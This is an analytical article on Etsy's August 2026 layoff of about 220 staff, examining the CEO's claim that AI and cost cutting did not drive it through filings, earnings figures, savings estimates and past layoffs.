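# Etsy's August 2026 layoffs and its CEO's statement that AI did not drive them

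## What did Etsy announce in August 2026?

Etsy is an online marketplace based in Brooklyn, New York, where small sellers offer handmade and vintage goods. On 5 August 2026 it announced that it would cut about 220 jobs, or 12% of its workforce, mostly among the people who design and build its website and app. Its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, told employees the same day that neither artificial intelligence (AI) nor a wish to cut costs drove the decision. Several US technology firms had named AI as the main driver of their own job cuts that year, and Dunham (2026), in *Etsy cuts 220 jobs to sharpen focus and accelerate growth*, contrasted Etsy with them.

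### How Etsy makes money

Etsy launched in 2005 and quickly won devoted buyers and sellers with its "keeping commerce human" ethos and its focus on small vendors with original products, according to *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings* (Wahba, 2026). The listings range from jewellery, clothing and art to furniture and rugs. Etsy neither makes nor stocks these products. By mid-2026 it had 5.7 million active sellers and 87 million active buyers (people who had bought at least once on Etsy in the past twelve months), and it made its money from a cut of what buyers paid.

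Suppose a shopper pays $100 for a vintage lamp, with postage and sales tax included. Etsy's gross merchandise sales (GMS), the total value of goods sold through the marketplace, rise by the full $100, since the measure takes in tax and shipping charges, according to Home News Now's *Etsy Q2 results show signs of resilience for online marketplace* (2026). Etsy's own revenue rises by only about $26. That share is the take rate, which stood at 25.9% in the second quarter of 2026, as Retail TouchPoints' *Etsy Cuts 12% of Workforce to Move Faster* (2026) reported. Of the $26, going by that quarter's figures, about $18 is what Etsy terms marketplace revenue, mostly fees for listing an item, selling it and taking the payment. The other $8 is services revenue, mostly advertisements that sellers buy to put their goods in front of more shoppers. Most of the remaining $74 goes to the seller, who still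 has to cover the lamp and the postage. (These are averages. A seller who buys no advertising keeps more.)

Etsy therefore does well when people buy more, which it breaks down into the number of active buyers, how often they buy and how much they spend per order. The average active buyer accounted for $124 of GMS in the year to June 2026, which across 87 million people comes to nearly $11 billion. Etsy relies on software for much of the work of raising these numbers, including search results, recommendations, the app's home screen and notifications that bring back lapsed customers. The August cuts fell mainly on the product and engineering staff who build these features.

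### From the 2023 peak to August 2026

Active buyers peaked at around 93 million in 2023 and fell about 7%, to 86.5 million, by the end of 2025. Wahba attributes much of Etsy's trouble to the goods on offer. To grow, Etsy had let in resold and mass-produced items that shoppers could find on other sites. AI-generated art and bot-created listings then eroded buyers' trust. Sellers complained that such listings outranked their own work in search and undercut it on price, and many left. Etsy also faced competition from Amazon and Walmart, and from newer rivals Temu and TikTok Shop.

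Over the same years, Etsy also bought other marketplaces, which it later sold. It bought Depop, an app for second-hand fashion, for about $1.6 billion in 2021, near the top of the pandemic boom in online shopping, according to The Next Web's *Etsy is cutting 12% of its staff*. It sold Reverb, a marketplace for musical instruments, in June 2025. On 15 February 2026, it agreed to sell Depop to eBay for $1.2 billion, according to its first-quarter *Shareholder Letter* (2026). The sale closed on 30 July, and Etsy reported it that day in a *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when something important happens. According to the filing, Etsy received about $1.4 billion in cash after adjustments and interest raised the price. Etsy announced the layoffs six days later, when it had only one marketplace left.

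Patel Goyal had been chief executive for seven months by August. Etsy (2025) had announced that she would take over on 1 January 2026 and that her predecessor, Josh Silverman, would become executive chair. She had worked at Etsy since 2011, most recently as president and chief growth officer, overseeing engineering, marketing and strategy.

Sales had begun to recover around the time she took over. Etsy (2026) reported a slight rise in the marketplace's GMS for the last quarter of 2025, and two more quarters of growth followed. In her message to staff, Patel Goyal wrote that her first priority had been to get the business growing again, and that Etsy now needed the "team, culture, and organization" for a further stage of growth.

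### The restructuring plan

Etsy's audit committee, acting on authority delegated by the full board, approved the restructuring plan on 3 August, and Etsy made the plan public two days later. The basic facts come from Etsy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 5 August, which finance chief Charles Baker (Lanny Baker in most press reports) signed.

Etsy planned to cut about 220 employees, roughly 12% of its workforce, leaving about 1,600. It estimated charges of about $35 million, mostly cash for severance, benefits and related costs. It expected to substantially complete the cuts by the end of the third quarter on 30 September, less than two months after the announcement. Etsy warned that its estimates were preliminary, that legal requirements might delay the timetable, and that the changes might disrupt its business.

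Etsy issued a shareholder letter with its second-quarter results on the same afternoon as the Form 8-K. It attached part of Patel Goyal's message to employees (the memo) to the Form 8-K. In the memo, she told staff that most of the cuts would be in the Product and Engineering group.

She also set out what leavers would get. Human Resources Director's *Not AI-driven* gives the terms:

- at least 16 weeks of severance pay, and more for longer service;
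- continued healthcare support for up to twelve months, or a cash stipend outside the United States;
- a cash payment in recognition of their 2026 bonus and of company shares that were soon to become theirs;
- pay for unused holiday;
- immigration support, which matters to foreign staff whose right to stay in the country can depend on their job.

The 16-week minimum matches what Retail Dive reported for Etsy's December 2023 layoffs. The $35 million estimate averages about $159,000 for each of the 220 people. At an illustrative salary of $180,000 (not an Etsy figure), the minimum 16 weeks' pay would be about $55,000, which would leave about $104,000 per person for the other items on the list.

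### The reason Etsy gave

Etsy said in its Form 8-K that the plan was meant to simplify its structure "to improve coordination and speed of decision-making". Patel Goyal gave more detail in the shareholder letter, promising "fewer silos to reduce handoffs, and flatter, faster teams" that could take on broader problems. She also said Etsy would invest in getting customers to buy more often and keep coming back.

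In management language, a silo is a department that works to its own goals and queue of tasks. A handoff is when one department passes work to another and waits. A flat organisation has few layers of managers between the person doing the work and the person who can approve it.

In 2026, Etsy shifted its app's home screen from relying heavily on items a shopper had recently viewed towards fresher, newer listings, as Patel Goyal told analysts on the earnings call that Customer Experience Dive (2026) covered. How Etsy divided up the work is not public, but in a company with a separate department for each skill, it would go roughly as follows. A product manager (the person who decides what to build and why) writes a proposal. A design department draws the new screen when it has time. A machine learning department, whose software uses past data to predict which items each shopper is likely to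 want, adjusts the ranking. App engineers build the screen, analysts test it on a fraction of users, and marketing rewrites the notifications to match. If the work waits a week at each of these five handoffs, the change takes five extra weeks, and any disagreement between departments has to go to a manager senior enough to overrule both sides.

A company can instead put one or a few people from each of those departments on a team with a single target, such as the share of buyers who purchase again within 30 days. The designer and the engineer can then talk the same morning. Test results go to the people who can act on them, and the team can drop a bad idea without asking five departments to change their plans. But specialists see less of others in their own field, two teams may build the same tool without knowing it, and in a flatter company each manager has more people to look after.

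Such a reorganisation can eliminate jobs even if AI plays no part. Some people in a large company coordinate schedules between departments, chase approvals or manage other managers, and a company with fewer departmental boundaries and fewer layers of management needs fewer of them. But Etsy could in principle have rearranged the same 1,820 people into better teams without shrinking by 12%, so its stated reason explains the new structure more easily than the job cuts.

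The reason also predated August. In September 2025 Etsy merged its top product and technology posts and gave the combined job to Rafe Colburn, until then its chief technology officer, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Etsy puts its CTO in charge of product* (2025). Colburn reported to Patel Goyal. In February 2026 management told analysts that it had reorganised the company "around customer outcomes rather than functional silos", according to Finviz's *Etsy Q4 2025 earnings call transcript*. It had brought product and engineering together so that a team would be responsible for a customer's whole experience. It had also put customer support and the staff who police the marketplace under one leader, and reorganised marketing around goals such as purchase frequency instead of separate channels.

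This history partly supports Etsy's account, because the company had been pursuing the same idea for almost a year and did not invent it to justify a layoff. But it also makes the account harder to accept in full. In February, management told analysts that the reorganisation had already led to "fewer handoffs". Six months later, Etsy gave fewer handoffs as the reason for laying off 220 people. The first round may have changed the reporting lines but kept the surplus posts, which would not be unusual, though Etsy has not said this happened.

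Patel Goyal explained the timing in a passage of the memo under the heading "Why now", which Steiner (2026) quotes in *Etsy Announces Layoffs after $1.4 Billion Infusion in Cash*. She granted that staff might wonder about layoffs just as results were improving. She answered that progress let Etsy act "from a position of strength", and that teams were about to start planning for 2027. She did not want them to build those plans around "an organization we already knew needed to change". This is a plausible explanation for acting in August rather than January, and it fits the September deadline.

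She also told staff that Etsy would keep hiring in areas important to its strategy. Morton's *Etsy Lays Off 220 Employees, Cutting 12% Of Workforce In Restructuring* reports that the company planned to keep investing in product and engineering, the group losing the most people, as well as in customer operations, machine learning, marketing, trust and international growth. On the earnings call, Patel Goyal spoke of building strong cross-functional teams and "deepening our machine learning expertise". So Etsy was changing the mix of people in its technical teams as well as their number.

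It is hard to say how far Etsy changed that mix, because it did not publish a breakdown of the 220 jobs by role, seniority or country. "Most" of them in Product and Engineering could mean 115 people or 215. The severance terms include a stipend for staff outside the United States, so the company had at least provided for cuts abroad, but it gave no numbers. It also released only part of the memo and did not say how many people it meant to hire, or by when. The missing breakdown by role is the most serious gap, because Etsy's stated reason, fewer silos and flatter teams, would explain the cuts fairly well if the people who left were mainly managers and coordinators, but much less well if they were mainly engineers who wrote and tested code.

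## What exactly did the CEO say about AI?

In her memo to staff, Patel Goyal wrote, "These decisions weren't driven by AI." She also wrote that AI was changing how everyone at Etsy worked and which skills the company needed. She and an Etsy spokesperson clearly denied that AI had taken over the work of the people leaving, but they were much less clear about whether it had influenced the cuts in some other way.

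### The memo

Alongside the denial, Patel Goyal wrote that Etsy's future depended on "the creativity, judgment, and expertise of our people", as *Human Resources Director* reported. She saw an opportunity to "combine talented people with powerful new technology" and said the company should "not replace one with the other".

McLymore's Reuters report, *Etsy lays off 12% of workforce as part of restructuring plan*, quotes another part of Patel Goyal's message. "AI is changing how all of us work," she wrote, and it would continue to change how Etsy built products and solved problems. She said that as the tools evolved, the skills Etsy needed, the ways its people worked together, and the capabilities it built had to evolve too.

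Saying that AI did not drive the layoffs means that it was not the main reason for them, which is a weaker claim than saying that it played no part. A family that moves for a new job can truthfully say that rent did not drive the move, even if rent helped them choose the street. Many people use "driven by" loosely, so the verb alone proves little, but Patel Goyal did not make the stronger claim.

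The phrase about how people work together also matters, because the restructuring plan was meant to change that. If AI requires people to work together differently, it could be one reason for the plan. Patel Goyal's wording does not rule this out, though she did not make the connection herself. Etsy had also been trying to break down silos since at least the previous September, for reasons it did not attribute to AI.

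### The shareholder letter and the earnings call

Patel Goyal described the restructuring differently to investors. In the shareholder letter's passage on it, which Home News Now quotes at length, she wrote about structure, cost and timing, and said the aim was "to lean in during a period of strong momentum". Elsewhere in the letter, she called Etsy's character as a "human-centered marketplace" its greatest strength, according to Retail Dive. That remark is about what sets Etsy apart from its competitors, not how many engineers it needs.

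On the 6 August earnings call, the CEO linked the restructuring to machine learning. She said Etsy wanted more expertise in it "so we can translate advancements into better experiences at scale", Customer Experience Dive reported. She described the changes as an investment in "concentrating our talent where we can have the greatest impact". Finance chief Baker also spoke of "expanding and strengthening our team's machine learning skills", according to The Next Web.

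Etsy told its staff on Wednesday that AI had not driven the decisions, and told investors on Thursday that the changes were partly meant to build expertise in machine learning, which is a branch of AI. The two statements are consistent if "AI" in the memo meant the newer tools that people fear will take their jobs, such as chatbots and coding assistants, and "machine learning" meant the software that has long ranked Etsy's search results. Most employees probably read the memo that way. But Etsy did not define either term, and the distinction has become less clear as companies build the newer models into search and recommendations.

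Patel Goyal also talked on the call about AI for shoppers. PYMNTS's *Etsy Uses AI to Fix Its Discovery Problem* lists three uses she named, which are making Etsy more personal, making its goods easier to discover, and learning how people will shop through conversational tools. One such tool is a gifting assistant that lets buyers describe a person or an occasion in ordinary language instead of typing search terms. These uses of AI in the product do not show whether AI tools had changed how much work an Etsy engineer could do.

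### The "two truths"

Later in August, an Etsy spokesperson explained the wording in Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs*. The spokesperson said the company had "wanted to find a way to acknowledge those two truths", namely that "this is not a reduction because we're replacing people" and that "there are skills that are needed as AI becomes expected".

The explanation to Axios is narrower than the memo, because it denies only that AI replaced people and presents AI's effect on skills as equally true. When Etsy announced the cuts, a spokesperson had repeated the memo's broad denial, telling Morton that AI did not drive them. The two versions are compatible, but the later one suggests that Etsy mainly meant replacement when it wrote "driven by AI".

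The spokesperson also said that leaders now had to be "very specific and intentional" about their reasons if they did not want to look like "just one of the many". Etsy therefore chose its words deliberately, and partly with its reputation in mind, so it is fair to read them closely. The statement could still be true, but Etsy had a reason to put the more welcome facts first.

### Four things "driven by AI" could mean

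People who hear that AI drove a layoff probably picture software doing the work of those who left. AI can also lead a company to cut jobs in at least three other ways, and Etsy has addressed some of these more fully than others.

| Meaning | How AI leads to the cut | Etsy's position |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI now does the tasks of the job | Denied |
| Skills change | AI alters which skills the company wants, so it cuts some jobs and hires for others | Partly conceded |
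| Moving payroll money into AI | The company cuts jobs to pay for AI, whoever does the work afterwards | Left open, though the denial of cost cutting counts against it |
| Cutting ahead of AI | The company expects AI to do more later and cuts now | Left open |

Patel Goyal and the spokesperson both firmly denied replacement, in nearly the same words. But suppose twelve engineers maintain Etsy's checkout page, and with AI coding assistants ten can do the same work. AI has not taken over any one person's job, and the ten who remain are a fair example of talented people combined with powerful technology. Yet the company needs two fewer engineers because AI now does a sixth of the team's work. Many people would call that replacement, but it is not clear that Patel Goyal would. Her denial is therefore strongest if replacement means a machine taking over a whole role.

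Patel Goyal said that AI was changing the skills Etsy needed, and the company planned to strengthen machine learning while cutting mostly in Product and Engineering. The Next Web noted that the cuts fell hardest on the teams Etsy wanted to rebuild. A company in that position might lay off ten engineers who build web pages and hire five who train ranking models. Etsy did not say that it had done this, or that any of the 220 people lost their jobs because they had the wrong skills. If some did, AI would be a cause of those cuts in an ordinary sense, because Etsy would have had no reason to make them without the change in skills.

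People can lose their jobs when a company moves payroll money into AI, even if AI does none of their work. If an engineer costs a company $250,000 a year and its bill for AI computing rises by $25 million, cutting 100 engineers covers the increase. The Next Web describes Visa's cut of 2,600 jobs as this kind of swap, meant to fund AI and a type of digital currency.

Baker said on the call that Etsy was spending more on AI and computing in 2026, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). He added that total spending on hosting, bandwidth and technology was still in line with the company's plans, because Etsy had found "offsets in other places" and changed how it used its systems. This probably means that Etsy saved on other infrastructure and did not need payroll money to pay for AI. But "other places" could include salaries, and Baker did not say in those remarks where the offsets came from.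 Patel Goyal wrote in the memo that saving money was not the objective. If that is true, the layoffs were not meant to free up money for AI.

Etsy may still have cut jobs because it expected AI to reduce the number of people it needed. In the memo's "Why now" passage, which Steiner quotes, Patel Goyal wrote that the decisions reflected "where Etsy needs to go next" and not the current quarter or year. She wanted to shape the company's future "proactively rather than react to it", and she expected AI to keep changing how Etsy built products. She could have written all of this because she thought each engineer would get much more done in 2027, or simply because she wanted the new organisation in place before annual planning began, which is the reason she gave. Her line about not replacing people with technology is about the future, so it counts somewhat against the first explanation. But it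 doesn't rule it out, because a company can expect to combine people with technology and still expect to need fewer people.

### Where the denial appears

Item 2.05 of Form 8-K covers the costs of layoffs and closures, and SEC rules require a company to describe there the facts and circumstances that led to its plan. Etsy wrote that its plan was meant to fit the organisation to the company's "long-term strategic priorities", partly by simplifying its structure. It did not mention AI in that item. Since strategic priorities could include almost anything, including AI, this text neither supports nor contradicts the CEO's denial.

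The denial is in the memo, which Etsy attached under Item 7.01, the item companies use to release information to all investors at once. Etsy specified that the memo was not "filed" for the purposes of Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Securities lawyers describe such a document as "furnished" to the SEC.

Whether a company files or furnishes a document affects who can sue over a false statement in it and what they have to prove. Under Section 18, investors who relied on a false or misleading statement in a filed document when they bought or sold shares can sue for their losses if the statement affected the price. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. To avoid liability, the company has to prove that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false. Furnishing the memo avoids liability under Section 18. It also keeps the memo out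 of the documents Etsy would use to sell new securities, unless Etsy chooses to include it. A company can be liable for a false statement in those documents even if it made an honest mistake.

The general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, still applies. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and it covers filed documents, furnished documents and remarks on an earnings call. The SEC can enforce it, and investors can sue under it. To win, investors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that the statement mattered to a reasonable investor, and that it caused them a loss.

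An investor who wanted to challenge Patel Goyal's six words would therefore need something like an internal plan that derived the number of job cuts from expected gains from AI. Even then, Etsy could argue that AI was only one factor, because "driven" is a loose word. Showing a loss would be even harder. The Next Web reported that Etsy's shares slipped 1.6% after hours on 5 August, when investors were reacting to the quarterly results, a share buyback and the layoffs at the same time. This rule protects people who buy or sell securities, so the employees to whom Patel Goyal addressed the memo could not sue under it merely for being misled about why they lost their jobs.

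Etsy's use of Item 7.01 for the denial looks routine and doesn't suggest an attempt to reduce its legal risk. The SEC's rules treat information under that item as furnished unless the company chooses otherwise. Etsy also furnished its shareholder letter, as is normal for quarterly results, and it had used Item 7.01 for the memo about its December 2023 layoffs. Investors also lose little protection in practice, since they rarely sue under Section 18 because they must show that they actually read the statement and relied on it. The denial carries somewhat less legal weight than the reason Etsy gave in Item 2.05, but a knowing lie in it would still expose Etsy to legal risk.

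### How the headlines split the message

Most people who heard about the layoffs never read the memo, and what they learned about AI depended on which half of the CEO's statement an editor picked for the headline. McLymore's Reuters story included both halves, and its original headline mentioned only a restructuring plan. Inside Retail published the same text as *Etsy culls workforce*, with a headline that continued "but AI is not to blame". Allwork.Space also ran the story, as *Etsy Cuts 12% Of Its Workforce* (2026), and the rest of its headline quoted Etsy as saying "AI Is Changing How All Of Us Work".

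Both headlines go beyond the memo. Inside Retail's "AI is not to blame" states the company's claim about its own motives as fact and drops the qualification in "driven", so someone who saw only that headline would conclude that AI had nothing to do with the cuts. The Allwork.Space headline quotes Patel Goyal accurately but places her words where a reader will take them as the explanation for the layoffs, which she had expressly denied. Someone who saw only this headline would probably conclude that AI had caused the cuts.

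Other outlets also led with the denial, but handled it more carefully. Channel Insider's *Etsy to Cut 220 Jobs* (2026) attributed the denial to the chief executive in its headline and mentioned AI's effect on product development later in the article. Retail Dive put the denial and that effect side by side, and said that under Patel Goyal, Etsy was "embracing dichotomies".

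## Was it about cutting costs?

Patel Goyal told employees that savings were "a consequence of these changes" and "not the objective". McLymore also quotes her as saying that Etsy had not started with "a cost reduction target or a goal of making Etsy smaller". She wrote to investors that this was "not a cost-cutting move". Etsy's finances in August mostly fit that account, because the company was profitable and growing and had plenty of cash. But on the day Etsy announced the layoffs, it told investors that it expected the cuts to raise its profit margin within the year.

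Patel Goyal's denial is about how the work began. She did not deny that the savings were large, or that they had influenced how many people Etsy laid off. A company can start redesigning its teams without a savings target and adopt one later, when its finance department works out what the new design will cost. The deciding question is whether Etsy would have made the same cuts if they had saved nothing. Outsiders can't know that, but Etsy's accounts give some idea of how badly it needed the money and what it planned to do with it.

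### Second-quarter results

Etsy's revenue for the quarter was $668.3 million, about 3% above the analysts' consensus cited by Retail TouchPoints. Marketplace GMS rose 7.5% to $2.6 billion, above the $2.48 billion to $2.53 billion Etsy had forecast in April. The company raised its full-year forecast for GMS growth from low to mid single digits. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment and software, was 23.7% of revenue according to Barchart, or about $158 million.

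Companies that are forced to cut jobs usually have falling sales, a shrinking margin or dwindling cash, and Etsy had none of these. Spending in the group that lost the most people was not out of control either. According to Etsy's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the marketplace's product development costs rose 3.6% from a year earlier, while its revenue grew 7.6%.

The growth was less secure than it appears from the headline figures, though. In the April letter, Etsy attributed part of the rise in average order value to exchange rates, the end of a US tariff exemption for low-value parcels, and the price increases sellers made in response. It expected these effects to fade. In the second quarter, Etsy still had 0.4% fewer active buyers than a year earlier. (*Etsy CEO addresses friction of AI vs. human creativity* (James, 2026) reported that the number rose in the third quarter,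 for the first time in two years.) Gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as payment processing, fell from 73.2% to 72.4%.

Etsy forecast slower GMS growth of 4% to 6% for the third quarter. Bank of America analysts thought "the bigger question" was whether growth would last into the fourth quarter and 2027, Retail Dive reported. Managers who expect growth to slow have an ordinary reason to cut costs while results are still good, which is compatible with Patel Goyal's description of acting "from a position of strength".

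### Why reports of the results disagree

News reports in August gave Etsy's GMS growth as either 7.5% or 1%, and its result as either a profit of $114.3 million or a loss of $46.7 million. All four figures are correct. They differ because Etsy had sold two marketplaces, Reverb and Depop.

Reverb explains the difference in GMS growth. Etsy owned it until 2 June 2025, so Reverb's sales count towards the second quarter of 2025 but not that of 2026. Etsy put them at $153 million for the earlier quarter. The Etsy marketplace alone grew from about $2.40 billion to $2.58 billion, or 7.5%. Adding Reverb's $153 million to the earlier figure makes it about $2.55 billion, and growth falls to 1%. Revenue growth varies in the same way, depending on which businesses the earlier figure includes:

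| Businesses included in the second quarter of 2025 | Revenue in that quarter | Change to $668.3 million in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Etsy marketplace only | $611.5 million | +9.3% |
| Etsy and Reverb | $629.1 million | +6.2% |
| Etsy, Reverb and Depop | $672.7 million | −0.7% |

Barchart apparently used the last of these comparisons when it described Etsy's sales as flat. The figures for the Etsy marketplace alone are the most useful for judging the layoffs, because Etsy was reorganising that business.

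The loss comes from Depop. Once a company agrees to sell a large part of its business, accounting rules require it to report that part separately, as discontinued operations. The businesses Etsy was keeping earned $114.3 million after tax, but discontinued operations lost about $161 million. The company as a whole therefore lost $46.7 million, which is the first figure AP's *Etsy* (2026) gave.

The Next Web attributed the loss to the sale of Depop itself, but Depop's trading losses, together with taxes and costs connected with the sale, are a more likely explanation. The sale closed on 30 July, a month after the quarter ended. It would also normally have produced a gain, because Etsy sold Depop for $1.4 billion and had valued it at only about $342 million after liabilities on its balance sheet at the end of March. In any case, Etsy no longer owned Depop when it announced the layoffs, so the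 loss gave it little reason to cut people who worked on its main marketplace.

Comparisons with the previous year overstate Etsy's profit growth. Profit from continuing operations more than doubled from $45.6 million, but the earlier figure included a $25.4 million currency loss and a $5.1 million loss on selling Reverb. Retail Insight Network reported that operating income rose from $90.2 million to $245.1 million in the first half of the year. Without a $101.7 million write-down of Reverb in early 2025, the rise would have been about 28%, which is still strong growth for a company announcing layoffs.

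### How much the cuts save

Etsy did not give a figure for the savings in its Form 8-K, but a rough estimate is $55 million a year. This assumes that each of the 220 people cost the company $250,000 a year in cash, including the $180,000 salary from the earlier severance example, a bonus, benefits and payroll taxes. At that rate, the savings would cover the one-off charge of $35 million, or about $159,000 per person, in less than eight months.

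Etsy's revenue in the year to June 2026 was about $2.76 billion, so $55 million is 2% of it. If Etsy spent none of the savings, its profit margin would rise by about two percentage points. The result depends on the assumed cost per person:

| Assumed yearly cost per person | Yearly saving | Time to recover $35 million | Gain in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $44 million | 9.5 months | 1.6 points |
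| $250,000 | $55 million | 7.6 months | 2.0 points |
| $300,000 | $66 million | 6.4 months | 2.4 points |

These sums leave out pay in company shares, which cost Etsy $53 million in the first quarter. At that rate, share pay averages about $116,000 a year for each of some 1,820 employees, although executives probably pull the average up. The full saving is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

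Etsy's forecasts for investors use adjusted EBITDA margin, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items, as a share of revenue. Those other items include share-based pay and restructuring costs. When Etsy lays someone off, the measure includes the savings on salary and benefits but not the cost of severance. A layoff therefore improves the measure more than it improves Etsy's cash flow, at least in the first year.

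In April, Etsy forecast a margin of 28% to 30% for 2026. In August it raised this to 29% to 30%, and Morton reported that the new range already included the savings from the restructuring. The midpoint rose by half a percentage point, or about $14 million on yearly revenue of roughly $2.8 billion. If all 220 people left the payroll by the end of September, Etsy would save a quarter of the yearly $55 million in the last three months of the year, which is also about $14 million.

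The layoffs alone could therefore account for the whole improvement in the outlook. But Etsy's second-quarter margin was also 29.2%, above its forecast of 27% to 29%, which added about $8 million compared with the middle of that forecast. The savings and the better quarter together come to about $22 million, but Etsy raised the midpoint of its outlook by only $14 million. Etsy may have planned to spend the difference, or it may just have been cautious, and the forecast range is too imprecise to tell which.

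This is the best evidence against Patel Goyal's account. By 5 August, Etsy had estimated the savings and decided to let at least some of them add to that year's profits. But this does not prove that Etsy laid people off to save money. A company that lays people off in August and hires others over the following year saves money in the meantime, and an honest forecast has to include those savings. According to Morton, Etsy told investors that the restructuring would lower operating costs "in the near term", which is consistent with those costs rising again later.

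Etsy had also promised to keep hiring and investing, including in the group that lost the most people. Patel Goyal and Baker did not name an amount, so Etsy could keep the promise by spending $5 million or $50 million. Spending the entire saving on staff at the same average cost would bring the workforce back to about 1,820, and spending half would pay for 110 people.

Etsy's 2027 accounts should make it clearer what happened to the savings. If the company spends little of them and nothing else changes, its margin should rise to about 31%, with the workforce still near 1,600. The layoffs would then have worked as a cost cut, whatever Etsy intended. If the margin stays around 29% or 30% while spending on product development or marketing grows faster than sales, Etsy will probably have reinvested most of the savings.

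### The share buyback

On 3 August, the day it approved the restructuring plan, Etsy's audit committee authorised the company to buy back up to $2 billion of its own shares. In a buyback, a company uses its cash to buy its shares from investors, and each remaining share then represents a larger part of the business. The authorisation equalled about a quarter of Etsy's market value, which was $8.2 billion according to Barchart.

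The Next Web listed Etsy among many profitable technology firms that were cutting staff in 2026 "while spending freely on AI and buybacks", and called talk of speed and focus "standard cover". The savings from the layoffs were too small to pay for the $2 billion buyback announced the same day. At $55 million a year, they would take 36 years to reach that amount. The sale of Depop had brought in $1.4 billion days earlier, and Etsy had held another $1.6 billion in cash and investments at the end of March, against about $650 million of debt due within a year.

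Well before August, Etsy had also planned to buy back more shares. It told shareholders in April that selling Depop would let it "further accelerate" repurchases. It had already bought $145 million of shares in the first quarter, and it bought about $250 million more in the second. The new authorisation has no expiry date, and Etsy can suspend it at any time, so it may spend less than the full $2 billion. The buyback would very likely have gone ahead without the layoffs. The shared date may mean little, because audit committees usually meet just before a company publishes quarterly results.

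The buyback does show how easily Etsy could have afforded to keep the 220 people. On the assumption above, a year of their pay and benefits is less than 3% of the amount the committee authorised for buying back shares. This supports Patel Goyal's claim that Etsy was not acting out of financial need. But companies also cut costs when they don't need to, to make more profit. Saving $55 million a year would, after tax, add about 9% to what Etsy's continuing operations earned in the year to June. A buyback would divide that larger profit among fewer shares.

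In the shareholder letter, Patel Goyal wrote that she was increasingly confident Etsy could create long-term value for shareholders. She said this confidence was "reflected in our improved outlook for 2026" and in the buyback, according to Retail Insight Network. Because the improved outlook included savings from the layoffs, she was indirectly presenting those savings to investors as good news. This is compatible with describing the savings as a consequence of the layoffs, though a welcome one.

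Etsy's shares fell 1.6% in after-hours trading on 5 August in response to its results. They had closed 0.7% lower that day, but the results weren't out yet, so that earlier fall was probably not a response to them. If the layoffs had surprised investors, and investors had believed that Etsy would keep all the savings for good, a 9% increase in profit should have pushed the price up noticeably. Perhaps they expected Etsy to spend the money, had already expected cuts, or disliked something else in the results. One evening's trading is not enough to show which.

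### The layoffs of 2017 and 2023

Etsy cut about 22% of its staff in 2017. The company had lost $421,000 in the first quarter, after a profit of $1.2 million a year earlier, according to Fortune (2017). Black-and-White Capital, an investment firm that owned 2% of the shares, called on Etsy to explore a sale. Chief executive Chad Dickerson soon stepped down, and Josh Silverman, then a board member, replaced him. Five weeks into the job, Silverman told Fortune that the restructuring was about concentrating on the areas that would create the best experience for buyers. Like Patel Goyal nine years later, he explained the cuts as a matter of focus, even though Etsy was then under financial pressure.

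In December 2023 Etsy cut about 225 people, or 11% of the marketplace's workforce, almost exactly the size of the 2026 layoff. In 2023 the company openly cited costs. Etsy's *Form 8-K* (2023) listed "reduce operating costs" as one purpose of the plan. Silverman told employees that gross merchandise sales had been essentially flat since 2021 while employee expenses had grown, and that this was not sustainable. He also made arguments that reappeared in 2026, writing that a "leaner, more agile team" would let Etsy concentrate on its main priorities and "move bold and fast".

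The filings give some support to Patel Goyal's account. In 2023 Etsy listed lower costs as a purpose of the layoffs in Item 2.05, the part of the form subject to stricter liability rules, but it did not do so in 2026. GMS was also growing in 2026, after stalling in 2023, which is consistent with her account. The estimated charge per person works out at $159,000 in 2026, compared with between $111,000 and $133,000 in 2023. Part of the difference may be due to higher pay in product and engineering, and to the cash that departing employees received in 2026 for shares that were about to vest.

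But Etsy had more reason to be open about cutting costs in 2023 than in 2026. In 2023 its staff costs had outgrown its sales, and investors would have wanted to hear about savings. By 2026 Etsy was trying to persuade them that it was growing again, and openly cutting costs would have fitted badly with that message.

The headcount figures also cast some doubt on the claim that Etsy had no goal of becoming smaller. After the 2023 layoffs, Etsy expected to have about 1,770 people on its core marketplace team, roughly as many as in early 2022. By August 2026 the company had about 1,820 employees. If the two figures count the same kinds of staff, Etsy had added back a net 50 or so of the 225 jobs it cut in 2023. The 2026 plan cuts headcount to about 1,600, nearly 10% below the level after the 2023 layoffs. Etsy may not have set out to shrink, and only later hiring can show whether the reduction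 is temporary.

Etsy made both earlier cuts before employers commonly blamed AI for layoffs, and Silverman did not mention AI in the published part of his 2023 memo. A cut of 12% is therefore within the normal range for Etsy, and its size alone is no evidence that AI was involved. The same history makes the denial of cost cutting a little harder to accept, because in both cases the chief executive talked about focus or agility while the company had financial reasons to shrink its payroll. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Etsy was under more financial pressure in 2017 and 2023 than in 2026.

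### A new chief executive and a smaller company

New chief executives often reorganise early, before they have to defend the existing structure as their own. Silverman did so within weeks in 2017. Patel Goyal took seven months, and she had been one of his senior executives, so the structure she inherited was partly hers. Her appointment helps explain why Etsy reorganised in 2026 and not in 2025. It explains the number of job losses less well, because a new leader can move teams and replace managers without cutting 12% of the staff.

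Selling Depop may also have left Etsy with more people than it needed. A company that sells a business often keeps the staff in departments such as finance, legal and human resources who supported it alongside the company's other businesses. Accountants call the expense of keeping them stranded costs. Depop accounted for about 12% of the group's GMS in the first quarter, at $349 million out of $2.8 billion. Etsy had also sold Reverb the year before, so a head office built for several marketplaces now had only one to run.

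The timing of the layoffs fits this explanation, but most of the jobs cut do not. Stranded costs would lead to cuts mainly in head-office departments, whereas most of Etsy's cuts were in Product and Engineering. Some engineers may have worked on systems that the marketplaces shared, such as payments or fraud detection, but they probably weren't most of the 220. Cutting any staff Etsy no longer needed after the sale was cost cutting in the ordinary sense, even if the company never set a target.

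## Did AI play a part all the same?

AI probably influenced which engineers Etsy wanted to employ, but there is little sign that it had taken over the work of the 220 people who lost their jobs. Etsy builds AI into its marketplace to rank search results and place advertisements, which gives it a reason to hire specialists. Its engineers also use AI tools to write software, which could let fewer people do the same amount of work. The company has published a lot about AI in its products but very little about how its engineers use it.

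### AI in the marketplace

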